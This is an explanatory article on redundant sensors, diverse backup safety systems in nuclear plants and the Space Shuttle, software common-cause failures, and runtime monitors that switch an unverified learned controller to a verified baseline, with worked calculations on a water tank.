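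O'Hara and colleagues describe an experiment by Reising and Sanderson that tested this effect on 44 students running a simulated pasteuriser. Half had a full set of sensors, while the others had a minimum set with the missing values calculated. Within each half, some used a conventional piping diagram and others a graphical display that drew the relationships between measurements. The students had to work out whether a fault lay in a sensor or in the process. Those with the graphical display and all the sensors did best and were the only group to diagnose more than half the faults correctly. Those with the same display but the minimum set of sensors did worst.

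### Two out of three

Sensors can also check each other. A common arrangement has three of them measure the same quantity and acts when at least two agree. If each misses high water on 1 demand in 1,000, and their failures are independent, any of the three possible pairs can defeat the vote, with a probability of about

3 × (1/1,000)² = 3 in a million

The same calculation applies to false readings of high water, so a single bad sensor can neither stop the pump needlessly nor keep it running when it should stop. Two sensors cannot protect against both errors. Compared with one sensor, letting either of the two stop the pump causes about twice as many needless stops, while requiring both to agree causes about twice as many failures to stop when needed.

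Failures with a shared cause make the vote much less reliable, as they did with the identical overflow channels earlier. If they make up 15% of failures, the share Hauge and colleagues recommended assuming for process transmitters, they alone would defeat the vote on at least 1.5 demands in 10,000, or 50 times as often as independent failures would.

Voting can also discard the only correct reading. If silt blocks the pipes to two of the three transmitters, both may go on showing three metres while the water rises, and the voting logic will reject the third. Three different kinds of sensor are less likely to fail together, but they will disagree more in normal use because ripples and temperature affect them differently. The engineer therefore has to allow a wider tolerance before treating a difference as a fault.

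### Misleading water levels at Fukushima

The tsunami of March 11, 2011 left the crews at Fukushima Daiichi without most of their instruments. The batteries for Unit 1 were in the basement of the turbine building, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix H*, a timeline of the accident. Staff connected other batteries in series to supply the 24 volts that the transmitters needed. Some displays came back immediately. Others also needed 120-volt mains power, but with the transmitters running, staff could measure the signal behind the control panel with a hand-held tester and calculate the level or pressure from it.

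The revived water-level gauges had power, but their readings were still misleading. Each gauge compared the pressure in two water-filled pipes. One pipe led from low in the reactor vessel, so its pressure depended on the water level inside. The other, the reference leg, was supposed to stay full to a fixed height. When heat and falling pressure boiled water out of the reference leg, the pressure difference shrank, and the gauge showed more water than the reactor contained.

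In the Investigation Committee's example, the pressure should be 90 kilopascals in the reference leg and is 60 in the vessel pipe, a difference of 30. If the pressure in the reference leg falls to 80, the difference is only 20. This error of 10 kilopascals moves the indicated level by more than a metre. The committee concluded that the gauges could have read several metres too high.

At 7:55 on the morning after the tsunami, one channel in Unit 1 showed water 5 centimetres above the top of the fuel and the other showed it 10 centimetres below. TEPCO, the plant's owner, published these readings in *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit1 Parameters of Water level and Pressure* and warned that some indicators might not be working properly. In May, after calibrating the gauges, TEPCO found that the fuel might have been completely exposed. Power Magazine's *TEPCO: Most Fuel at Daiichi 1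 Melted* puts the resulting meltdown at roughly 15 hours after the earthquake, about two hours before those readings.

Later that day both channels settled at about 1,700 millimetres below the top of the fuel and stayed there. The committee noted that the level should have risen when crews injected water and fallen when they stopped, the same reasoning as the balance check at the tank. It then calculated what the gauges would show if both pipes had boiled dry as far as the cooler containment wall, where evaporation would stop. The result was 1,853 millimetres below the top of the fuel for Unit 1 and 1,744 for one gauge in Unit 3, which had read 1,800 for almost nine hours. The close match strongly suggests that the readings no longer reflected the water level in the reactor. Because the two Unit 1 channels agreed, a vote between them would have accepted their readings.

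### Instruments for use during an accident

Nuclear plants rely on accident-monitoring instruments to show whether water covers the fuel, whether the containment is holding and whether radiation is escaping. These instruments must keep working in conditions that would ruin ordinary equipment. According to O'Hara and colleagues, NRC reviewers assess them for redundancy, independence, predictable behaviour, diversity and layered defences.

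Heat, steam and radiation are the obvious threats to the instruments. The Fukushima transmitters were of a type that had passed tests after 38 days in steam at up to 100°C. In another test, equivalent pressure transmitters spent more than 530 hours in radiation of about 7.4 sieverts an hour, enough to kill most people exposed for about an hour. Their error was about 0.87% of the measuring range, which would be 7 centimetres on Unit 1's water-level gauge.

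The Investigation Committee therefore thought it unlikely that the transmitters themselves had failed. The tests covered the electronics, but the gauges also depended on a full reference leg, which the accident emptied. For an instrument to work during an accident, its whole system has to survive, including the pipe, the water in it, the cable and the power supply.

An independent instrument also needs a wide enough range. Several instruments at Three Mile Island went off scale because their designers had not expected such conditions, so the operators lost readings they needed to diagnose the accident. Mechanical gauges need no electrical power and are less sensitive to radiation, but someone must enter the reactor building to read them.

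### Falsified readings

Attackers can use malware to falsify readings. While Stuxnet, disclosed in 2010, was interfering with Iranian centrifuges, their operators saw normal readings. A balance check inside an infected controller would not reveal this, because an intruder who can falsify one reading can falsify the others to match.

The check becomes useful again if at least one measurement reaches people by another route. At the tank, this could be an outlet meter with a mechanical counter that no computer can change. An intruder might make the screen show a steady three metres, but the flows and levels on the screen would soon stop matching the amount of water the counter recorded. If staff also store the counter's readings where the controller cannot alter them, they can repeat the calculation for any past week.

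### How crews respond to bad readings

A second instrument helps only if somebody notices that it disagrees with the controller and acts on it. O'Hara and colleagues reviewed standards, experiments and plant records to learn how failing digital equipment affects reactor operators. They also worked through 22 possible faults in the controller of a valve that supplies water to a steam generator. An early version of the study appeared in 2010, and the NRC added the study's recommendations to its control-room design guidelines in 2020. The study covers only accidental faults, excluding sabotage and cyberattacks.

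One experiment it covers used two crews from nuclear plants in a simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Each crew handled five scenarios, four of them with missing or incorrect readings during an accident. The crews noticed the bad readings in most scenarios but not all. They usually succeeded when someone pointed out an odd reading to the whole crew, who then compared it with other instruments or opened a valve and watched whether the reading changed as it should. They missed faults while concentrating on another problem or on the details of a procedure. Two crews are too few for statistics, but most of the other experiments relied on students and very simple simulations.

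Plant records include faults that no one noticed for a long time. At one plant the main alarm panel froze, and more than an hour passed before an operator saw an alarm on a printer and realised that the matching window on the panel had not lit up. At St. Lucie Unit 2 in 2006, a software error made the calculated flow of water slightly too low. This made the reactor's power appear lower than it was, so the operator raised it above the licensed limit.

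In the valve controller, 17 of the 22 faults left automatic control working, and 8 of those gave the operators no indication and would remain hidden until something else failed. The other five disabled automatic control, so the crew had to take over. Information about each of these five appeared somewhere in the control room, but none set off an alarm. O'Hara and colleagues recommend alarms for faults in the instrument system itself, a visible mark on doubtful readings, a clear difference on screen between measured and calculated values, and training with failed instruments.

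### Whether more displays confuse crews

Extra instruments can make a crew's work harder. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident at Three Mile Island, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed them fell more than two hours behind. The Halden crews also needed extra time whenever readings conflicted.

Moray and colleagues, in a study that O'Hara and colleagues review, tested a display that combined readings from 35 sensors into a single shape. The display generally helped people detect and diagnose faults, but when one sensor failed, the whole shape became very hard to interpret. With separate gauges, the other 34 readings remained usable. This favours keeping some simple gauges separate rather than merging every measurement into one display.

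In the pasteuriser experiment, additional sensors on the same graphical display took students from the worst results to the best, which also suggests that sensors and displays have different effects. Most extra sensors do not need their own display, because a computer can compare their readings and alert the crew only when they disagree by more than a set threshold. That computer may be faulty or compromised, so people still need a few gauges they can read directly for the quantities that determine whether the plant is safe. US reactors with digital safety systems must have some control-room displays that are independent of those systems.

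The crew also needs to know in advance what to do when the readings disagree. At the tank, a written rule could require the operator to stop the pump by hand whenever the outlet counter and the screen cannot both be right, and to measure the water level with a stick before restarting the pump.

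## Backup systems that share no software with the controller

A rule to stop the pump by hand works only if somebody notices the problem in time. Where people would be too slow, an automatic backup such as the float switch has to act instead. A reactor or refinery needs a larger backup because it has to combine several measurements and operate many valves and pumps. Designers give the backup a different program, or build it from relays and analog circuits, so that one software defect doesn't disable both the controller and the backup.

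### Diverse actuation in a nuclear plant

A reactor has a control system for normal running and a protection system that shuts it down when a measurement crosses a limit. In a digital plant, the protection system usually has several channels running identical software, so a single defect could disable all of them. A diverse actuation system is a smaller backup that can then shut the reactor down quickly and start emergency cooling.

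Westinghouse's AP1000, a reactor design in use in the United States and China, has a backup system that shares no software with the controller. Separate sensors measure a few quantities, such as the water level in the steam generators. The backup compares these readings with fixed thresholds and acts only when two channels agree. Its thresholds lie beyond those of the main protection system, so the main system acts first if it is working.

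The two systems also trip the reactor by cutting power at different points. The main system opens circuit breakers to cut power to the devices holding the control rods above the core. The diverse system cuts the same power at the generators that supply it. Either way, the rods fall into the core under their own weight and stop the chain reaction. The diverse system also stops the turbine and opens valves that start the emergency cooling.

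The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which its staff use to review digital systems, allows a diverse system to have a lower quality class than the main protection system. The plant's owner must show that the diverse system will work reliably in accident conditions, that it can keep the plant within its safety limits, and that the same defect is unlikely to affect both systems. The owner can also rely on existing equipment, such as the separate system many plants have for when a routine disturbance should trip the reactor but the control rods do not go in.

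The two systems may both send commands to the same valve, so a priority module determines which command the valve follows. This module is one weak point, because a fault in it could block both systems. The NRC wants safety commands to override routine control, but some equipment has more than one safe state. A valve in a pipe through the containment wall might have to open to let cooling water in, or close to keep radioactive material from getting out, so engineers have to settle the order of priority in advance.

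A partial failure of a protection system can also be harder to deal with than a complete one. If a defect allows only one division of the emergency cooling to start while the display indicates success, operators may need longer to find the problem than if no cooling had started. A backup that takes its own water level measurements can still respond because it does not depend on the display.

A fault in equipment that both systems command can defeat both, as with the shared relay at the tank. The NRC's June 2026 report on digital failures describes a 2011 event at Oconee 2 in South Carolina, when an incorrect torque value prevented containment isolation valves from closing.

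The designers may also be wrong about which parts contain software. The same report describes a plant that discovered, years after installation, that the relays controlling its emergency diesel generators contained embedded software. Engineers tend to think of relays as simple electrical switches, so a backup that looks free of software on a drawing may not be.

### Safety instrumented systems in process plants

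If the example tank held petrol instead of water, an overflow could cause an explosion. A fuel depot would protect such a tank with a safety instrumented system, separate from the controller that runs the pump. Three level transmitters, each with its own opening in the tank and its own cable, send readings to a unit called a logic solver. When at least two readings pass four and a half metres, the logic solver switches off the current to a solenoid valve. The solenoid valve then releases the compressed air holding the tank's inlet valve open, and a spring pushes the inlet valve shut.

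A cut wire, a power failure or a failed logic solver has the same effect as a high petrol level, because each one removes the current. Many faults are therefore safe, but each one also interrupts deliveries.

An ordinary programmable controller could do the same job, but it usually handles many other tasks, so one fault can affect several functions. The NRC report notes that chemical companies therefore separate safety functions from process control and use different hardware, software and interfaces for each.

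The international standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by how often they fail when needed. Level 1 functions fail on between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands, and each higher level fails a tenth as often, up to level 4 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The type of logic greatly affects the level a system can reach. The figures below are from a 2010 edition of the Norwegian handbook, as cited in the NRC report. Each is the total for the input, processor and output of a single channel.

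| Type of logic | Dangerous failures per million hours | Share with a common cause (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard programmable controller | 12.4 | 7% |
| Programmable safety system | 8.0 | 5% |
| Hardwired safety system | 0.10 | 3% |

A failure that stays hidden until the next test lasts, on average, for half the time between tests. With one test a year (8,760 hours) and no self-testing, a single programmable safety channel would be out of action for

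8.0 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.035

of the time, so its logic would fail on about 1 demand in 29. That is only level 1. If automatic self-tests caught 90% of the failures and staff repaired them at once, the logic would fail on about 1 demand in 285, which is level 2. The hardwired channel reaches about 1 in 2,300, or level 3, without any self-tests. These numbers rest largely on manufacturers' estimates and expert judgement, and manufacturers often leave out mistakes in design and installation, so a real plant may do worse. Hardwired logic also becomes unwieldy when a plant has hundreds of measurements to combine, and every change to it means rewiring.

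The weakest part of a backup system is often something other than its logic. An inlet valve that has stood open for a year may stick when its spring should close it, so crews test valves as well as electronics. They usually bypass a channel to test it, and if they forget to remove the bypass, the tank is left without that channel. Programmable safety systems also need a connection for loading new software. A backup can itself be a target, as in 2017, when the Triton attack reached a plant's safety system.

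### The Space Shuttle's fifth computer

The Space Shuttle had five identical flight computers. The four primary computers ran the same flight software and checked every few milliseconds that they agreed. In the original design, the fifth handled less critical tasks. Any one of the four could fail without endangering the crew, but a defect in their shared software could have disabled them all.

Chevers's *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* describes two concerns that a review panel raised in the 1970s, while NASA was preparing the Shuttle's first landing tests: the complicated method of keeping the four computers in step, and the lack of any direct manual control. A Shuttle crew could not control the vehicle without a working computer, whereas Apollo crews, who also used a digital computer, could fall back on an analog control system or fire the steering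 jets directly.

NASA considered three remedies. The first was to add more checks to the primary software, but its engineers thought they had already taken every practical measure. The second was to pay another team to write a second complete version, which would be expensive and would duplicate functions a backup did not need. NASA chose the third, which was to have a separate team write a smaller program for the fifth computer. IBM wrote the primary software, and Rockwell, which built the Shuttle, was responsible for the backup.

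During ascent and landing, the backup computer received sensor data over the same data lines as the primaries. It also needed a small amount of data from the primaries to stay in step with them. According to Humphrey and Price in *Flight Software Fault Tolerance via the Backup Flight System*, it guarded against errors in that data by comparing the copies from the different primaries, checking that the result was plausible, and ignoring anything that arrived outside a set time window. The backup software sent no data to the primaries, so a fault in the backup could not corrupt them.

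The backup continuously calculated the Shuttle's position and course, but it did not control the flight until the crew pressed a button. Switches then transferred the data lines, sensors, engines, control surfaces and displays to the fifth computer. Its software restarted and read the current state of the equipment so its first commands would not jerk the controls. It also repeated any critical command sequences that had not finished.

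The backup could complete an ascent, hold the Shuttle steady in orbit, or return it to Earth, but it could not do most of a mission's other work. Its program had to fit into one computer's memory, whereas the primaries loaded new software for each phase of flight. The backup also had no second computer running alongside it to correct a hardware fault, though the crew could load a copy of its program into another of the five computers.

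Although the two programs had separate makers, they ran on the same model of computer and used the same sensors. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), both used the same programming language, and one company, Intermetrics, independently checked both. Intermetrics had also written part of the backup.

To save money, the backup team reused test data from the primary software. In one test case the two programs gave almost the same result, and both were wrong. Chevers writes that the error would not have had a major effect on the flight, but the team afterwards did more of its own analysis. The reused tests also mostly began from normal conditions, whereas a crew would engage the backup only after a massive failure, when the Shuttle might already be far off course. The team therefore devised about 100 extra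 cases with abnormal starting conditions and combined them into 37 test runs.

On the day of the planned first launch in 1981, the backup failed to synchronise with the primaries a few hours before lift-off, and NASA postponed the flight. A timing error in the primary software caused the failure. The backup exposed the error because it ran a different program; the four primaries could not, because they all ran copies of the same one. Engineers later concluded that the mission could have flown safely with the error, since the backup would have ignored the mistimed data and corrected itself once engaged.

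NASA had planned to remove the backup after the test flights. Near the end of those flights, it found that error reports for the primary software were falling gradually instead of dropping to almost nothing. It also expected to keep changing the software, and each change could add defects, so it kept the backup. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) reported that no crew had used it in flight, and none is known to have done so before the Shuttle retired in 2011. This is good evidence for the primary software, but it also means that the backup was never tested in a real emergency.

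### Whether different designs fail independently

The earlier calculation multiplied the float switch's failure probability by that of the four overflow channels, which is valid only if the switch and the channels fail independently. In the 1970s and 1980s, some computer scientists hoped to make software failures independent by having several teams write the same program separately. A vote among the versions would then override any one team's mistakes.

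John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program examined simulated radar data and determined whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran every version on one million more tests and compared its answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

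Each version was good on its own. Six never failed, and the worst gave the right answer on 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126.

| Versions failing on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

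Based on the published counts, a typical group of three versions with a majority vote would still have failed about 19 times less often than a typical single version. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed more than 600 times less often than a single version.

The researchers and Susan Brilliant traced the errors and found that some programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the harder parts of the problem. Other mistakes were unrelated but caused failures on the same inputs. They concluded that using different programming languages would not have helped much.

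Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained mathematically why this could happen, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers tend to go wrong on the hard ones. Let θ be the chance that a newly written version fails on a particular input. The chance that two separately written versions both fail on a random input is then

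average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the probability of joint failure if the versions failed independently, and the variance is the extra risk from uneven difficulty. Suppose 99% of situations are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, while each team has a 10% chance of mishandling any of the rest. One version then fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1 demand in a million. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times as high even though the teams never communicated.

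Algirdas Avižienis, whose group at the University of California, Los Angeles, had developed the voting method, and other critics of the experiment objected that the students had not followed a strict enough development process and that more thorough testing would have removed many of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested whether versions fail independently, not whether several versions are better than one. They had also warned from the start that their results came from a single small program. The objections are reasonable about the size of the effect, but engineers could multiply the versions' failure probabilities only if a stricter process removed the difficult cases or made different teams find different cases difficult.

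Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989) that two versions built with different methods can fail together less often than independent versions would, if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. At the tank, foam might cause an ultrasonic sensor to misread without affecting a float, while ice could jam the float and leave the sensor working. Two programs that process the same ultrasonic signal would have no such advantage. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a backup that is a second attempt at the same program than against one that measures something else and does a simpler job.

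### Software failures in service

Past software failures in aerospace suggest which differences between a backup and its controller are worth having. *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, a 2023 NASA study by Prokop, classified 55 software incidents between 1962 and 2023, about nine in ten of them in aerospace. The software produced a wrong output in 85% of the incidents and stopped or lagged badly in the other 15%. A watchdog timer, a common safeguard that acts when a computer stops sending signals, would therefore miss most of the wrong outputs. Restarting the computer would have solved the problem in only 4 of the 55 incidents.

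In 40% of the incidents, the software lacked code for a situation its designers had not anticipated. In 2007, F-22 fighters lost navigation and communications when they crossed the International Date Line. A second team given the same requirements could easily leave out the same case. None of the incidents came from a programming language, compiler or operating system. Prokop therefore recommends giving a backup its own requirements and tests, and considers a different language or platform less valuable.

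Copies of a program offer even less protection. On Ariane 5's first flight in 1996, a number too large for its storage format disabled the rocket's navigation computer. The backup ran the same software and had already failed for the same reason, and the rocket was lost.

These percentages describe publicly documented incidents, so they leave out most of the problems that a backup resolved without public notice. Several categories also depend on judgements, such as whether extra code would have prevented an accident. Prokop did not examine which systems had a backup or whether one would have helped, so the study supports particular design choices but does not measure their benefit.

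Nuclear plants keep more systematic records, but these also answer only part of the question. For its June 2026 report, Idaho National Laboratory searched 1,580 event reports that US plants sent to the NRC between 2016 and 2023. It found 43 digital failures, 23 in hardware and 20 in software. Digital failures caused 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor trips. The share of reports involving digital failures rose from 1.4% to 5.6%, mainly because the total number of reports fell by more than half.

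Earlier studies looked for shared failures. Brookhaven National Laboratory found 97 digital events in reports from 2005 to 2015 and classed 18 as actual or potential common-cause failures. EPRI examined 322 events from 1987 to 2006, of which 49 involved safety systems. In 27 of those 49, more than one redundant channel had the same defect, but EPRI found no case in which it had disabled a whole safety system. The only software defect that could have done so was in an automatic self-test, which might have blocked the signal to start emergency water injection, though operators could still have started the injection by hand.

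EPRI's result is encouraging, but safety systems seldom have to act, so a defect can sit in every channel for years without causing a failure. The records also rarely show how many devices were in service or how often they had to work. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) concludes that routine estimates of digital reliability need better data of this kind. In a broader industry database used in that study, 88.5% of hardware failures had no known cause. None of these studies compared plants with and without a diverse backup.

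### The US policy on shared digital failures

The US policy on such failures dates from 1993. In 2022 NRC staff asked the agency's commissioners to allow more use of risk calculations, including the option of leaving out a diverse automatic backup. The commissioners approved a revised version on May 25, 2023, and Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control*, a memo to NRC staff, set out the new text. The May 2024 guidance applies its four points:

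1. The applicant must assess the whole plant, including the proposed digital system, and show that it has found and dealt with weaknesses to common-cause failures. A system that matters more to risk needs a more thorough assessment.
2. The applicant must analyse each possible common-cause failure. It can calculate how the plant would respond under realistic conditions, use a risk calculation that also considers how likely the failure is, or do both.
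3. The applicant must show that it can reasonably prevent each failure, limit the consequences, or demonstrate that the failure adds little risk. If a failure does add significant risk and no other measure is adequate, the plant must have a diverse backup. The backup can be automatic, or manual if people can act in time.
4. The main control room must have displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, and the failure that disables the digital system must be unlikely to affect them. The applicant may propose something else if the plant would be equally safe.

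Designers can prevent a failure under the third point by building enough diversity into the digital system itself or by testing it completely. The NRC considers testing complete only if it covers every combination of inputs in every possible sequence. A device that reads three sensors, each with 4,096 possible values, has about 69 billion input combinations. Testing each combination once, at a thousand tests a second, would take more than two years. Adding a fourth such sensor would raise that to nearly 9,000 years, and testing every sequence would take even longer.

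An applicant can also accept a failure if its consequences are mild enough. For disturbances expected during a plant's life, radiation releases must stay within 10% of the dose guideline, and the reactor's cooling circuit must remain intact. The limits for rare accidents are looser, but the containment must hold.

The displays and controls in the fourth point do not have to be hardwired, so a second computer with different software could qualify. Veil's memo confirms that this part of the 1993 policy still applies. A second computer may be enough protection against a design defect, but a hardwired switch is a better defence against tampering. The policy concerns accidental defects, and plants deal with intruders under separate cybersecurity rules.

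### Whether a risk calculation can replace a backup

The best argument for the 2023 change is that some digital systems need more protection than others. If a shared defect stops the chillers that cool a control room, staff can cool it in other ways and shut down the reactor if those fail. A defect in the reactor trip system leaves them far less time to respond. Requiring a diverse backup for both would spend money and engineering effort on systems like the chillers, where it would do little good.

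A second system can also trip the reactor or open a valve when nothing is wrong, and each connection to the main system is another possible path for a fault. Supporters of the change can also point out that digital equipment monitors itself better than the ageing analog equipment it replaces, so a rule that makes upgrades harder may keep older equipment in service. EPRI found no complete safety-system failure in twenty years, which supports their view that the danger is small.

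The case against the change is that nobody has the data for the calculation. According to the NRC report, many engineers hold that no one can put a probability on a design error, because software with the error will fail every time the triggering conditions arise. Risk analysts do estimate such probabilities, but they disagree about what share of failures could affect more than one channel. EPRI has proposed treating 5% of digital component failures as potentially shared if the designers followed its engineering method, far below the 100% often assumed for identical software. If one channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000, the shared failure rate is 1 in 20,000 demands at 5% and 1 in 1,000 at 100%, so the choice of figure could determine whether an applicant passes.

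In its guidance, the NRC warns reviewers that some plants' risk models leave out details of digital hardware and software and some of the links between systems. A model that omits a shared network or power supply will make a backup look less necessary than it is.

The guidance provides some protection against overconfident calculations by requiring applicants to show that adequate safety margins remain, as well as that the estimated frequency of core damage changes little. The NRC's general design criteria separately call for two ways of controlling the chain reaction that work on different principles, one of them using control rods. Within these limits, a risk argument can be convincing for a system like the chillers, where even a pessimistic figure leads to a tolerable result. For the reactor trip system, the result depends on the number that the analysts cannot agree on, so a diverse backup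 remains much easier to defend.

The method is still developing. On March 5, 2026, the NRC released two draft volumes called *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*. As drafts, they do not replace the 2023 policy. Reviewers of the June 2026 report on digital failures called for better guidance on modelling these systems and for trial applications. The reviewers did not settle whether diversity in a design justifies omitting certain shared failures from a plant's risk model.

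### A British plant with a backup that uses no computers

Sizewell B, a nuclear plant on England's east coast that started up in 1995, has a primary protection system that uses microprocessors and a secondary one that has no computers. The secondary system makes its decisions with magnetic cores, small pieces of magnetic material wired to pass on a signal only when the right inputs are present. It covers the more frequent types of fault and can trip the reactor by itself. Hinkley Point C, a British plant now under construction, takes a similar approach. Its designers added a non-computerised safety system during the regulators' review.

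An American applicant with two computer-based systems has to show that they are unlikely to share a software defect. This is unnecessary for Sizewell B's secondary system, which has no software. However, the lack of software limits the system's functions and requires specialised equipment that few suppliers can repair. Both protection systems also depend on the control rods falling into the core, so the plant has an emergency system that can shut the reactor down by injecting boron, which absorbs neutrons, into the cooling water.

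## Switching from an untrusted controller to a simple one

Sizewell B's magnetic cores can shut down a reactor but could not run one. Operators who want to automate harder jobs, such as finding the cheapest way to run hundreds of pumps, may turn to a learned controller. This is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of numbers set during training. Nobody can work out from those numbers what the network will do in every situation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, describes complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts as out of reach.

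An operator can use an unverified controller if a simple, verified one is ready and takes over early enough. The Space Shuttle's crew had to judge when to press the button that engaged the backup, but an automatic switch needs an exact rule for when to engage it.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this kind of switching in 2001 as part of a design called the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to keep the safety of one controller while gaining the features of another. An advanced controller that nobody has verified runs the plant most of the time. The baseline controller performs less well, or only brings the equipment to a safe state, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor watches the plant and determines which controller's commands reach the equipment.

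*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) proposes that the monitor check whether the baseline controller could still recover the plant after a command. If it could, the command can go ahead, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise, the monitor rejects the command and the baseline controller takes over. This check does not require judging whether the command is good. A short verified program can confirm that an unverified program has put a list in order, but there is no such test for a command such as "run the pump at 70%", because its merit depends on what happens next.

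Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight-control software is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which airlines had flown for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

According to Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, dividing a development budget between different versions of a program can raise or lower reliability. A simple, reliable core for the critical functions matters more than how much the versions differ. This fits the experiment with 27 versions of a radar program, in which programmers working separately made mistakes on the same difficult inputs. A baseline controller has an easier job, so it avoids many of these difficulties.

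The design works only if engineers can verify three properties. Faults in the advanced controller must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the baseline controller. The simple parts must run on time, even if the advanced controller freezes. The baseline controller must work correctly through every fault the design is meant to withstand.

### The recovery region

A machine can be within all its limits and already be unable to avoid breaking one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit the wall but cannot brake in time. A monitor that waited for a limit to be reached would always switch too late.

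To define the right moment, let *x* be the plant's state, meaning all the quantities that determine what it will do next, such as the water level and the flow. Let *C* be the set of states that break no limit, and let φ(*t*, *x*) be the state that the plant reaches *t* minutes after the baseline controller takes over in state *x*. The recovery region *R* is

*R* = {*x* : φ(*t*, *x*) is in *C* for every *t* ≥ 0}

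The set *R* contains every state from which the baseline controller would keep the plant within its limits from then on. Engineers often also require the plant to settle into a stable condition. The monitor leaves the advanced controller in charge only if every state the plant could reach before the next check lies in *R*.

The example tank fills too slowly to make this urgent, so take a larger one that overflows at 10 metres. A learned controller runs its pumps to save electricity and can raise the level by up to 0.5 metres a minute. The baseline controller shuts the inlet valve and needs two minutes to stop the flow. In the worst case, water arrives at the full rate throughout those two minutes and the level rises by another metre. The highest level from which the baseline controller can recover is therefore

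10 − (0.5 × 2) = 9 metres

The water can also rise between two checks. If the monitor checks the level every Δ minutes, it has to switch at

9 − 0.5Δ metres

That is about 8.92 metres with a check every ten seconds, 8.5 metres with a check every minute, and 6.5 metres with a check every five minutes. The five-minute interval leaves more than a third of the tank unused.

Even 9 metres is cautious. If the valve closes steadily, the flow falls linearly to zero and only half as much water arrives, so the recovery region extends to 9.5 metres. Knowing the current conditions can also extend it. For example, when the only pump with power is a small one that adds 0.1 metres a minute, the baseline controller can recover from 9.8 metres. An engineer who can prove such things gains storage, but the argument becomes more complicated and may contain a mistake.

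The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If it returned control as soon as the level fell to 8.9 metres, the two controllers might alternate every few seconds and wear out the valve. Waiting until the level fell to 7 metres would prevent this.

### Computing the region for more complicated plants

Most plants have several quantities that affect each other, so engineers cannot find the region by subtraction. One method uses a Lyapunov function, written *V*(*x*), which works like the height of a ball in a bowl. Its value is lowest where the plant should settle, and it always falls while the baseline controller is running the plant.

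Suppose that a different baseline controller adjusts the tank's flow continuously to bring the level back to 6 metres, and that the gap shrinks at a rate of a tenth of its size per minute. If *e* is the distance from 6 metres, it changes at the rate −0.1*e*. Choosing *V* = *e*² gives a rate of change of

2*e* × (−0.1*e*) = −0.2*e*²

This is negative everywhere except at 6 metres, where it is zero. Since *V* can only fall, if it starts below 16 it stays below 16, which keeps the water within 4 metres of its target and under the rim. The method gives a region from 2 to 10 metres. Because it treats both directions alike, it leaves out levels below 2 metres, even if they would do no harm.

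With several quantities, engineers usually choose *V* = *x*ᵀ*Px*, where *P* is a matrix and *x* now measures the distance from the target state. If the state changes at the rate *Ax* under the baseline controller, they solve

*A*ᵀ*P* + *PA* = −*Q*

for *P*, where *Q* is a matrix that makes *x*ᵀ*Qx* positive for every *x* except zero. *V* then falls at the rate *x*ᵀ*Qx*. The region is the largest set of the form *V* ≤ *c* that stays within the limits, which has the shape of an ellipsoid, or stretched sphere. For plants that do not follow straight-line equations, the result holds only near the target unless engineers prove more.

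An ellipsoid can leave out many recoverable states. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the ellipsoid only as a target. Its program takes a block of starting states and calculates bounds on everywhere the machine could go from that block under the baseline controller. It accepts the block if every path stays within the limits and reaches the ellipsoid. Otherwise, it splits the block in two and tests each half. The calculation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the baseline controller, but it happens before the machine runs. During operation, the monitor only looks up whether the state lies in an accepted block.

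The monitor can instead predict live, repeatedly simulating a takeover from the present state and finding the smallest margin to any limit along the way. This requires no stored map, but each prediction has to finish before the next check, which is hard to guarantee on a small computer.

### When the model or the sensor is wrong

These calculations describe a model of the plant. Hobbs and colleagues point out in their 2021 tutorial that the guarantee no longer holds if the real plant differs significantly from the model. The table shows how high the water would rise if the tank's walls were tall enough to hold it. The monitor checks every ten seconds and switches at 8.92 metres.

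| What differs from the model | Highest level |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 metres |
| The pumps add 0.7 metres a minute, not 0.5 | 10.4 metres |
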